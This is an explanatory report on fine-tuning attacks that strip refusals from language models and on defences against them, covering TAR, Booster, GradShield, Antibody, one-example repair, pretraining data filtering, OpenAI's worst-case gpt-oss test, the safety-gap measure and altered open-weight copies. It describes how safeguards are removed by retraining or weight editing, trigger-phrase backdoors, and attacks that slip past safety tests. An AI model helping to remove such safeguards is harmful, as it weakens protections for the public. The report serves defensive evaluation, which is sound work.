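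1. Before training, set the lowest acceptable accuracy on the company's task and the highest acceptable rate of harmful answers.
2. Test the original model on that task and on at least 300 varied harmful requests. Add harmless requests that sound dangerous, to detect excessive refusals, and open questions, to detect emergent misalignment.
3. Choose the training settings by accuracy on the company's task, using data kept apart from the final test.
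4. Repeat the chosen training with at least three random seeds, and keep every resulting model for testing.
5. Give all the models the same requests under the conditions that users will have, including the product's instructions, answer format and range of temperatures. Collect the same number of answers per request from each model.
6. Score the answers with two judges. Have a person read the answers on which they disagree and a random sample of the rest.
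7. Report the results for every seed, and release only a copy that has itself passed. If one seed fails, find out why before releasing another.

Because every model receives the same requests, the company can compare them request by request. Suppose the original gives 6 harmful answers to 300 requests and the retrained model gives 15. On three requests both fail, on three only the original fails, and on 12 only the retrained model fails. If retraining had made no difference, each of the 15 requests on which they differ would be equally likely to go either way. The probability that at least 12 of them would count against the retrained model is

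$$\frac{\binom{15}{12}+\binom{15}{13}+\binom{15}{14}+\binom{15}{15}}{2^{15}} = \frac{576}{32{,}768} \approx 0.018$$

A result this lopsided would occur by chance less than 2% of the time, so the company should treat the increase as real. The other seeds then show whether the increase comes from the training in general or from one unlucky run.

*GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a release rule that a hosted service could automate. The provider fine-tunes the model and releases it if it passes a safety test. Otherwise, the provider removes the training examples that seem most damaging, retrains the model and requires it to pass tests of both safety and utility. After a fixed number of failures, the provider rejects the job. In almost all of the paper's experiments, one round of filtering was enough.

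A company that adopts this rule should test utility in the first round too, because a model that produces nonsense may pass a safety test. It should also keep some harmful requests for a final check, because repeated testing gives an unsafe model more chances to pass by luck. If that chance is 5% on each independent test, the model has about a 40% chance of passing at least one test in ten.

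## Whether refusals can be made to survive retraining

In independent tests so far, no defence has enabled a model to both stay capable and reliably refuse harmful requests after full-strength retraining. A provider that runs the training itself has better options, because it can inspect the data, change how the model learns from it and repair the model afterwards.

Hossain and colleagues group defences by when they act.

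| When it acts | What it does | Who can rely on it | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Makes refusals harder to train away | Any developer, including one that publishes weights | TAR, Booster |
| During fine-tuning | Removes harmful examples or reduces their influence | Whoever runs the training | GradShield, Antibody |
| After fine-tuning | Restores refusals in the finished copy | Whoever controls that copy | Safety at One Shot |

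A company that adapts a downloaded model for its own product can also filter its training data and repair the model afterwards. An attacker with the same weights will skip those steps, so only a defence applied before release can protect open weights.

Hosted services may want such a defence too. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals* (Akram, Yenugu and colleagues, 2026) points out that privacy rules or contracts can stop a provider from inspecting all of a customer's data. Also, a provider that finds a damaged model may not know which examples damaged it.

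### Training against simulated attacks

The best-known defence for open weights is TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced. The developer rehearses the attack many times during training:

1. Give the model an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training.
2. Fine-tune a copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
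3. Measure how unsafe the attacked copy is, and compute the gradient that would make it safer.
4. Apply that gradient to the original model, together with a second gradient that preserves its behaviour on harmless text.
5. Discard the copy and repeat with another simulated attack.

The weights *θ* should therefore minimise

$$\lambda_1 \, \mathbb{E}\big[L_{\text{safety}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_2 \, L_{\text{ability}}(\theta)$$

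where attack(*θ*) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, the expectation averages over different attacks, and the two *λ*s set the balance between safety and ability. Ordinary refusal training minimises a safety loss at *θ* itself. That loss cannot distinguish the two-weight models (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), whose outputs are identical, but a loss measured after a training step can.

Step 4 approximates the gradient. Computing it exactly would mean tracing the effect of every weight through all 64 steps of the attack, which would take a lot of computation, so TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift added to the weights.

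The choice of safety loss matters a lot. When the researchers tried to maximise the attacker's loss on hazardous text, the model learned to make that loss very high for the first few steps, but the attack then recovered. Training the attacked copy to be as uncertain as possible about the next token hindered the attack throughout. For refusals, they used a preference loss instead.

The 2024 results were much stronger for hazardous knowledge than for refusals. On four-option questions about hazardous biology, Llama-3-8B-Instruct originally scored 70.5%. The TAR version scored 28.1% before any attack and averaged 35.2% after 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them much longer than the rehearsed ones. The best other method averaged 61.3%. TAR also lowered accuracy on other subjects, from 67.3% to 54.7%.

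In the refusal experiment, the TAR model gave harmful answers to an average of 63.9% of HarmBench requests after five attacks, compared with 72.5% for the undefended model. (The 63.9% comes from the paper's table; its text gives 61.7%.) So even by its developers' figures, TAR preserved only a small share of refusals. It also made the model noticeably worse on MT-Bench, where it scored 6.3 out of 10, compared with 8.1 for the undefended model.

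Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged that TAR's protection varied under LoRA-style training and under step sizes unlike those in the rehearsals. They expected later work to fix this easily. When Qi, Wei and colleagues repeated the biology tests, the best runs recovered most of the lost accuracy.

### How defended models did in TamperBench

Hossain and colleagues attacked the TAR model its developers had published. Its worst-case StrongREJECT score was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's 0.88. But before any attack, it scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model and 0.10 for guessing. The researchers attribute 8 points of this 27-percentage-point gap to answers in the wrong format and the rest to wrong answers.

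The loss of ability makes the 0.12 hard to interpret, because a less capable model can get a lower StrongREJECT score without refusing more often.

The researchers also applied seven defences themselves to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, using the settings from the original papers. Two, CTRL and T-Vaccine, reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 0.07 and 0.09, no better than guessing, yet malicious attacks produced average StrongREJECT scores of at least 0.70. Four others left the average within 0.04 of the undefended model's on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models.

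CRL, a published defence, trains a model to keep its activations on harmful requests well apart from those on harmless ones. It helped only against harmless fine-tuning, after which the CRL version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.26, compared with 0.35 without the defence (lower is better). Under malicious attacks, both versions averaged 0.85.

Hossain and colleagues also tuned two defences, Booster and a version of TAR, because settings from an older paper may work poorly on a newer model. Booster simulates one step of harmful training and applies a penalty proportional to the resulting fall in loss on harmful examples. If the loss falls from 5.0 to 4.0, the penalty is proportional to 1.0. Training then favours weights from which the same step would reduce the loss less.

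Each defence was tuned against a weakened attack of at most 64 steps, in which only 2% of the data was harmful. Booster then reduced the StrongREJECT score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. The TAR version reduced it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Under the full attack, every defended model scored at least 0.82, whether or not its defence had been tuned.

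The weakened attack resembles a short hosted fine-tuning job in which a customer has failed to remove a few harmful examples, and Booster might be worth using in that case. Booster gives little protection to open weights, because an attacker can run the full attack. Kuo and colleagues also showed that editing the weights directly can defeat defences against fine-tuning.

Combining defences may also involve trade-offs. Akram and colleagues combined Booster with Vaccine, which trains a model to stay safe when its internal representations shift. The combination produced the least harmful content after an attack, while a version with only Booster refused most often, on 50% of requests. But the test used only ten requests and one run per setting. Five refusals out of ten are compatible with a true rate from about 19% to 81%, so the result is only a reason to measure refusals and harmful content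 separately.

### Claims of thousands of steps

In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) found that defences across the field do worse in outside tests than their developers claim. Developers often report that a defence withstands training on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best ones withstand around several hundred training steps.

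Part of this gap may come from the units. A training step usually processes several examples, so 500 steps at 16 examples each would cover 8,000 examples. Hossain and colleagues quote both figures in steps, which makes the contrast look sharper than it does in the review. But units can't explain the conflicting results for TAR, because the outside testers repeated its developers' own attacks.

Casper and colleagues also observe that models that withstand several rounds of fine-tuning tend to lose general knowledge and fluency. They argue that enough training can undo any safeguard, so a defence can only make the attack slower and more expensive. Even a good defence may add little time or expense, since thousands of training steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

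### Filtering and reweighting a customer's data

A provider that controls the training can prevent much of the damage by removing the examples that would cause it. GradShield, from Hu and colleagues, estimates how much each training example would weaken refusals. It starts from a safety score *S*, which compares how strongly the model favours a typical first word of a refusal over a typical first word of a compliant answer when it receives a harmful request. A training step of size *η* on example *z* changes this score to approximately

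$$S(\theta^{+}) \approx S(\theta) - \eta \, \nabla L(z) \cdot \nabla S(\theta)$$

where *L* is the training loss. The product of the two gradients is the example's harm score. Suppose ∇*S* is (2, −1). An example with the gradient (3, 1) has a harm score of 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5, so a step of size 0.01 lowers *S* by 0.05. An example with the gradient (1, 2) has a harm score of 0 and leaves *S* unchanged. He and colleagues used a similar comparison of gradients to find the most damaging harmless examples, and GradShield uses it to remove them.

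The provider computes these scores once, using the original model and a single harmful request. This takes about as long as one pass through the training data. GradShield then compares how well one and two bell-shaped curves fit the scores. If two curves fit much better, the data probably contains a separate harmful group, and GradShield sets the cut-off between the groups.

Hu and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 damaging examples. The table compares attack success rates with and without filtering by Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe.

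| Damaging examples | No defence | Llama Guard | GradShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful answers | 98% | 7% | 1% |
| Training in total obedience, nothing openly harmful | 75% | 53% | 1% |

The second row shows the advantage of scoring an example by its effect on the model instead of by its content. Filtering did not reduce performance on the summaries in either case.

GradShield works less well when most of the data is harmful. With 90% harmful examples, the attack success rate was 95% after one round of filtering and 25% after two. A provider that tests the model after each round would still reject it. The method depends on that test, which Hu and colleagues assume is reliable. They exclude attacks that could evade the test, such as harmful behaviour that appears only after a trigger phrase.

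Antibody keeps every example but gives the suspicious ones less weight. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, first harden the model in much the same way as Booster does. During fine-tuning, they then compare the probability of the customer's answer *y* with that of a standard refusal:

$$r = \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_\theta(\text{refusal} \mid x)}$$

Each example's weight is proportional to *e* raised to the power *r*/*τ*, where *τ* is a constant that controls how sharply the weights differ. If *τ* is 1 and a batch contains a harmless example with *r* = 2 and a harmful one with *r* = −3, their weights are 0.993 and 0.007. Ordinary training would give each 0.5.

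When 20% of the retraining data was harmful, Antibody reduced the average rate of harmful answers from Llama-2-7B from 33.6% to 7.0% across four datasets. The rate was below 1.5% on film reviews, news and mathematics, but 24.2% on general instructions. Lisa, an older method that alternates between the customer's data and safety examples, had a rate of 11.4% on general instructions. That test was a single run with five times as many passes through the data, so the type of data may not be the only reason for Antibody's higher rate there.

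The mathematics experiment shows how much each part of Antibody contributes. Hardening alone reduced the rate from 23.9% to 13.0%, and reweighting reduced it further to 4.4%. Training the model to keep refusing after a simulated harmful step brought it down to 1.2%.

Reweighting depends on the model's own tendency to refuse, so it would probably do little about harmless-looking examples that weaken refusals. The model would give those examples a normal weight.

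### Repairing a model with one refusal

The provider can also restore the refusals after fine-tuning. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) did this in *Safety at One Shot* by training the damaged model on one harmful request paired with a refusal. The table shows attack success rates in percent.

| Model | Original | After 100 harmful examples | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.5 | 95.5 | 0.0 |
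| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 23.6 | 98.5 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.1 | 98.8 | 10.0 |

The repair hardly affected what the models had learned from customers' data. A Llama model trained on mathematics mixed with 100 harmful examples scored 84.7% on mathematics before and after the repair. The researchers also repaired GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's hosted service, using ten examples, the minimum the service allowed. Training on harmless database queries had raised the model's attack success rate from 0% to 12.4%, and the repair returned it to 0%.

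Some refusals reduce harmful answers more than others. For a Llama 2 model that gave harmful answers 95.2% of the time, a refusal of a general request about security reduced the rate to 0%, while a refusal to write malware reduced it only to 16.4%. Adding more refusals did little to improve safety and began to reduce performance on the customer's task.

To explain why one example can be enough, Zhang and colleagues split the gradient from a refusal into simple matrices of decreasing size. If their sizes are *σ*₁, *σ*₂ and so on, the share of the gradient in the largest *k* is

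$$\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_k^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$$

If three matrices have sizes of 3, 1 and 0.5, the first accounts for 9/10.25, or 88%, of the sum of the squared sizes. In Llama 3.1, the largest 20 matrices accounted for 92% of the gradient. The main directions from a single general refusal overlapped with those from the researchers' whole set of refusals by 0.83 to 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1, so training on one refusal moves the weights in much the same directions as training on hundreds would.

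The repair can work even when the provider doesn't know how the attack was set up. After Llama was trained to comply with requests containing a trigger phrase, attacks using the phrase succeeded 92.7% of the time. The repair reduced this to 0%, even though the repair example did not contain the phrase. For Mistral, the rate fell from 82.4% to 18.2%. Zhang and colleagues leave to future work defences against attackers who adapt to the repair.

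The tests of ability covered the customers' tasks, general knowledge and conversation. A model could do well on all of these even if it had started to refuse harmless questions about poisons or computer security. The repair also gives no lasting protection if the provider releases the weights, since anyone can then retrain the model.

The results for GradShield, Antibody and the one-example repair all come from their developers, and TamperBench tested only defences that act before release. The closest thing to an outside test is when other teams compare similar methods with their own, and the similar methods often do poorly. When Hu and colleagues tried Safe LoRA, which repairs a model by adjusting the weights after fine-tuning, the attack success rate was 99%, compared with 98% without a defence. In the Antibody experiments, models were more harmful on average with Vaccine than with no defence,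 at 40.9% against 33.6%. These comparisons may be unfair, because researchers have little reason to tune a competing method carefully, but they are still a reason to expect the newer methods to do worse when other teams test them.

### Removing dangerous knowledge instead

A developer can also leave dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start, so that the model is less dangerous if it loses its refusals. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the pretraining data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens.

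Their filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of keywords, which were about 8% of the pretraining documents. In the stricter version, they removed every flagged document. In the milder one, they ran a small classifier on the flagged documents from the final stage of pretraining and kept those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

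Multiple-choice questions make it difficult to measure what a model doesn't know. On the standard test of hazardous biology, a model that always chose the longest of the four answers would score 46%. The researchers therefore dropped questions whose answers other models could guess from the options alone. They also used a version in which the model never saw the options together. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

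The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text related to biological threats, over ten times as much as the post-training defences in the same study withstood. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text did not raise their scores either, but the same training quickly defeated circuit breaking, a defence that disrupts a model's activations on harmful subjects.

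This approach lasts longer than ordinary safety training, which leaves the knowledge in the model, because the attacker has to teach the model the subject. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), unlearning also tends to hide knowledge instead of removing it. Fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken leading unlearning methods.

Still, 10,000 steps are not a high barrier for a well-equipped attacker. Each of the longest attacks took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much the difficulty of obtaining suitable training data would hinder attackers.

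Filtering also can't stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and supplied a scientific abstract containing the answer to each. The filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking stopped them from doing so, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and the supplied text at once. The researchers point out that a person who has already found the right document may not need the model. But a model that knows a field might be better at finding and using such documents, and Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

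Filtering works better against some kinds of harm than others. Casper and colleagues conclude that it can durably remove knowledge of a whole scientific field, but not tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to answer harmful requests. Results also depend on how developers filter the data, and the review cites a test in which filtering gpt-oss's training data proved ineffective. In computer security, attackers and defenders use the same knowledge, so removing it would also hinder legitimate users. A filtered model that loses its refusals can still write a threat or a fraudulent email, because neither requires specialist knowledge.

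## Models and fine-tuning services in public use

Many of the models in these experiments are small or several years old. Developers now publish the weights of models with trillions of parameters, and some providers let customers retrain models whose weights stay private. Anyone who approves such a release needs to know what the model could do after a capable attacker retrained it. OpenAI tried to measure this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025.

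### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* assumes an attacker who has technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI's researchers took the attacker's role and retrained a nearly finished copy of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, with the company's best training methods.

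The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, while its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, stayed about the same. Removing refusals only gives access to what a model can already do, so the researchers also tried to make it more capable. They trained one version to answer biology questions using a web browser, and another on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text.

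The researchers mainly compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below "High" capability in both subjects. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The researchers also tested DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, three open-weight models that anyone could already download. The table shows how the retrained gpt-oss did on four biology tests.

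| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that people rarely write down | One point higher | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | Lower | Slightly higher than DeepSeek R1 |
| Open questions about creating biological threats | Lower | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished laboratory procedures | Lower | Clearly higher |

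The released gpt-oss scored zero on the open questions because it refused every one, while the retrained version beat the human experts' score of roughly 20%. The retraining was worth doing because a static test would not have revealed this improvement. The retrained model still did worse than experts at finding errors in procedures, even after training aimed at that skill. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the retrained model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

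Retraining helped much less in cybersecurity. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, by an amount that could be chance, and stayed below o3's. In simulated networks that required a series of steps, no model succeeded without hints. The original gpt-oss never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and tools, which the model's earlier training had already tried to improve.

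An attacker can also try many times. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. Someone searching a private copy of a program for flaws could make that many attempts, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

The study also tested a mild form of data filtering. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets in gpt-oss's pretraining by about half, but had not done so for o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability. After the same training to remove refusals, the two models did about equally well in biology, so halving the data seems to have made little difference. This doesn't contradict the stronger results of O'Brien and colleagues, who removed nearly all the text on their subject.

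### From the results to a release

*gpt oss*, OpenAI's safety report for the model, states that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High capability in either subject. The researchers wrote in their original abstract that their results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. In the version published at a 2026 conference, they wrote instead that the results led them to believe the net new harm was limited.

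The decision rested on whether the retrained model crossed OpenAI's threshold and how far its capabilities exceeded those of models people could already download. The second comparison was cautious in one respect, because the researchers retrained only their own model. Retraining DeepSeek R1 or Kimi K2 in the same way would probably have raised their scores and made gpt-oss look less unusual.

The absolute comparison is more likely to have been too optimistic. The researchers acknowledge that they had limited training data and gave the model fairly simple tools. Attackers can also keep working on the same weights for years, with methods that nobody had in August 2025. OpenAI can't reverse the release if one of those methods works.

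The researchers themselves point out another problem with relying on marginal risk alone. Suppose a score of 80 on some test indicates serious danger, and the best open-weight model scores 60. If each new release scores three points more than the last, every developer can truthfully call its own addition small, yet the seventh release scores 81. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published in November 2026 by the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, therefore also asks developers to review the cumulative trend.

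The framework also describes worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning as necessary before any release of frontier open weights. A model qualifies for unrestricted release only if the risk is broadly acceptable for both the original and maliciously retrained versions. Because a developer can't monitor or withdraw downloaded copies, an open-weight model would count as dangerous under the framework at a lower level of capability than a hosted one.

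### The safety gap

OpenAI's test combined two effects of retraining, the loss of refusals and the gain in ability. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, isolated the first. They define the safety gap as the difference in effective dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. A direct measurement would need realistic dangerous questions with expert answers, which would be hazardous to publish, so they estimate it from two separate tests:

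$$G = a'c' - ac$$

Here *a* is the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects, and *c* is the share of openly dangerous requests that it answers. The symbols *a′* and *c′* stand for the same measures after someone has removed the safeguards.

The researchers removed the safeguards from five Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. They did this by fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples or, for all but the largest model, by editing the weights to remove the refusal direction. Most of the original models answered fewer than 5% of dangerous requests about biology. Without safeguards, the models answered up to 95%. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy, which depended strongly on model size, ranging from about 55% for the smallest model to 85% for the largest.

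The next table is based on those accuracies and the simplifying assumption that both models go from answering 5% of requests to 95%.

| | 1 billion parameters | 405 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 55% | 85% |
| Effective capability with safeguards | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Effective capability without safeguards | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Safety gap | 0.50 | 0.77 |

The two models look about equally safe with safeguards. Once the safeguards are removed, both answer nearly everything, so the difference between them comes from their knowledge. The gap grew with size because larger models had more dangerous knowledge that their refusals had kept out of their answers, which can happen even if those refusals are no easier to remove. Dombrowski and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen 2.5 models with up to 72 billion parameters.

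The formula probably understates how much faster the danger grows, because random guessing gets a quarter of four-option questions right. If guessing is scored as 0 and a perfect result as 1, the two accuracies become 0.40 and 0.80. Knowledge then doubles from the smallest model to the largest, while the gap in the table grows by only about half. This correction may still be too small, because O'Brien and colleagues showed that a model can beat random guessing on the biology questions without knowledge of the subject.

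Multiplying two averages can also give the wrong result for an individual model. Suppose a model can answer correctly on half of the dangerous subjects and complies with half of the dangerous requests. The product is 0.25, but its effective capability could be anywhere from zero, if it complies only with requests it can't answer correctly, to 0.5, if it complies only with those it can.

The accuracy test uses the answer letter to which the model assigns the highest probability, so it can miss damage to the model's writing. When a judge rated answers to harmless trivia questions, the fine-tuned models typically scored 10 to 30 percentage points lower than the originals, with smaller losses in larger models. Removal by weight editing caused almost no loss. For fine-tuned models, especially small ones, the estimated gap may therefore be larger than what an attacker could use.

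A model with a small safety gap can still be dangerous, because it may have refused few dangerous requests even before retraining. For example, a model with an accuracy of 80% that answers 90% of dangerous requests before retraining and 95% afterwards has a gap of only 0.04. An assessor therefore needs to know the model's capability without safeguards as well as the gap.

### Open-weight models since gpt-oss

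Newer open-weight models are much better at cyberattacks than the ones in OpenAI's study. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, just before the planned release of its weights. According to their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), in one of ten attempts the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest US models. The network had no active defenders, so the test was easier than a real attack.

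Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the tasks in a static test of the hosted model. An attacker would therefore have had little reason to retrain the model to stop it refusing these tasks, although retraining could still have made it more capable.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 followed a month later. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the company announced the model on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights because it had become better at finding security flaws than planned. Z.ai published the weights two weeks later. It reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, up from 24.4 for its predecessor, GLM-5.2. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in turning known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. UK AISI and CAISI had measured 24% for GLM-5.2 and 32% for Kimi K3, so Z.ai's scoring agrees with theirs at least on the older model.

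Z.ai may be the first Chinese laboratory to publicly give safety as its reason for delaying open weights, according to a Concordia AI researcher quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Z.ai said it protects against misuse by screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks, but only the training carries over to a downloaded copy.

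Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in Anthropic's simulated tests. The same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with safeguards. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, a summary of the analysis, puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200. People can get past safeguards by prompting, editing or retraining, so the success rates describe the model's protection in general and aren't directly comparable with the fine-tuning results in other studies.

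Removing a model's safeguards matters more when the model is strong. Vonk reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had chosen not to release publicly, did so in 56 of 410. The difference could easily be due to chance.

Anthropic and Z.ai both have an interest in how people judge GLM-5.3. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells closed models, which can rely on protections outside the weights. Z.ai helped write the framework, which presents the GLM-5.3 release as an example of good practice because vetted security partners tested the model before anyone could download it. Early access for defenders gives no lasting protection against retraining, even if the partners did useful work.

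Moonshot chose a different precaution for its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company removed cyber-related data from the training text and reinforcement learning tasks, while trying to keep general coding skills. It said it did not want to release open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

An attacker who has removed the refusals could still try to train the missing skills back in. OpenAI tried this with gpt-oss and gained little, partly because the model had already been trained extensively to use tools. The gain might be larger for a strong coding model whose developer deliberately left security tasks out of its training. To find out, testers would have to retrain Kimi K3.1 Pro on such tasks and compare the cost with that of training a similar model whose original training included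 them.

Developers have often published much less than this. In 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues reviewed what three of them had disclosed. Meta said it had assessed chemical and biological risks but gave no methods or results, Alibaba reported a short test of its Qwen 2.5 models, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation of R1. As far as the researchers could tell, neither Meta nor Alibaba had tried to remove the safeguards before testing their models.

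### Altered copies in circulation

Once one skilled team has removed a model's safeguards and published the result, an attacker with suitable hardware can download and run it without doing any retraining. Hardware still limits who can run the largest models, and KIberblick gives 217 GB as the minimum for GLM-5.3. However, a single operator could run an altered copy as an online service, which others could use without that hardware.

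People make these copies in different ways. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* cites "uncensored" models including two based on DeepSeek's R1. The search company Perplexity retrained R1 itself to discuss subjects that the Chinese government censors. The makers of the other model removed refusals from a smaller version of R1 by editing its weights without any training.

An assessor should distinguish retrained models from copies edited to remove a refusal direction, because an edited copy gives no evidence of how well refusals withstand fine-tuning. Unlike removing a refusal direction, retraining can also add knowledge or skills. A published model's name often doesn't reveal which method its maker used, and some makers combine them.

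Counts of altered models are hard to interpret. Suppose a search of a public repository for "uncensored" finds 1,000 models. If people have repackaged each altered model in ten sizes for different computers, the search has found only 100 distinct models. Some of those will discuss politics or write erotic fiction and have little to do with weapons or crime. Others barely work, like the edited copy of Ministral 3 14B that Russinovich and colleagues tested.

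The same count can also be too low because it leaves out copies that people keep private, and serious attackers have good reason not to publish theirs. Download figures can likewise overstate or understate use, because automated systems may download one model many times and a single download can supply a service with thousands of users.

Neither figure measures harm. To show that an altered model contributed to a crime, an investigator would have to establish that the offender used it, that the original model would have refused, and that the answer helped more than an ordinary search would have. This evidence is easier to collect for hosted models. OpenAI can see the requests sent to its service, so it can report on people who use it to write phishing messages, but nobody keeps a central record of what people ask models running on their own computers. A lack of documented cases is therefore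 weak evidence that altered models are harmless.

According to the framework, developers can learn more indirectly by studying abuse of similar hosted models, examining the altered copies that people publish, and sharing incident reports. They can also try to build a hidden identifying mark into the weights so that investigators can trace a copy to its source, although such marks are harder to preserve when anyone can change the weights. None of these methods reveals what someone does with a private copy.

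### What remains of hosted fine-tuning

The best-known hosted service is closing. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page sets out how the company is withdrawing self-serve fine-tuning in stages.

| Date | Who can no longer start a fine-tuning job |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that had never run one |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days |
| 6 January 2027 | All remaining customers |

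OpenAI does not present the change there as a safety measure. Customers can keep using their retrained models until OpenAI retires the base models they were built on, so a model that stopped refusing harmful requests after retraining in 2026 could still be in use after the last deadline. OpenAI has already retired some older models. It was due to shut down the fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model used in the 2023 experiments by Qi and colleagues, on 23 October 2026.

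Other companies have continued to offer fine-tuning. Microsoft said it would continue fine-tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for customers who had signed up by 31 March 2026. For GPT-4o, it promised to keep training available until at least the end of September 2026 and to serve the retrained models until 31 March 2027. After OpenAI's announcement in May, the software company Tessl wrote that business customers could still fine-tune Google's Gemini through Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock. Some commercial services also retrain open-weight models. Huang, Balashankar and colleagues used one to remove refusals from GPT-OSS-20B.

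The risk differs between fine-tuning services, even when they use the same base model. One provider may let customers choose only the training data, while another lets them define a reward or download the fine-tuned weights. An assessor should ask which of these options a provider offers before relying on its safeguards.

Researchers have shown that checking training examples one by one is not enough to keep a hosted model safe. Providers also need to test the finished model before customers can use it and monitor its answers afterwards.

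OpenAI's withdrawal will remove one route for harmful fine-tuning but may not reduce the total amount of retraining. A company that still wants a specialised model can move to another provider or retrain an open-weight model itself. If it retrains the model itself, it also has to run the safety tests, because no provider checks the model before release.
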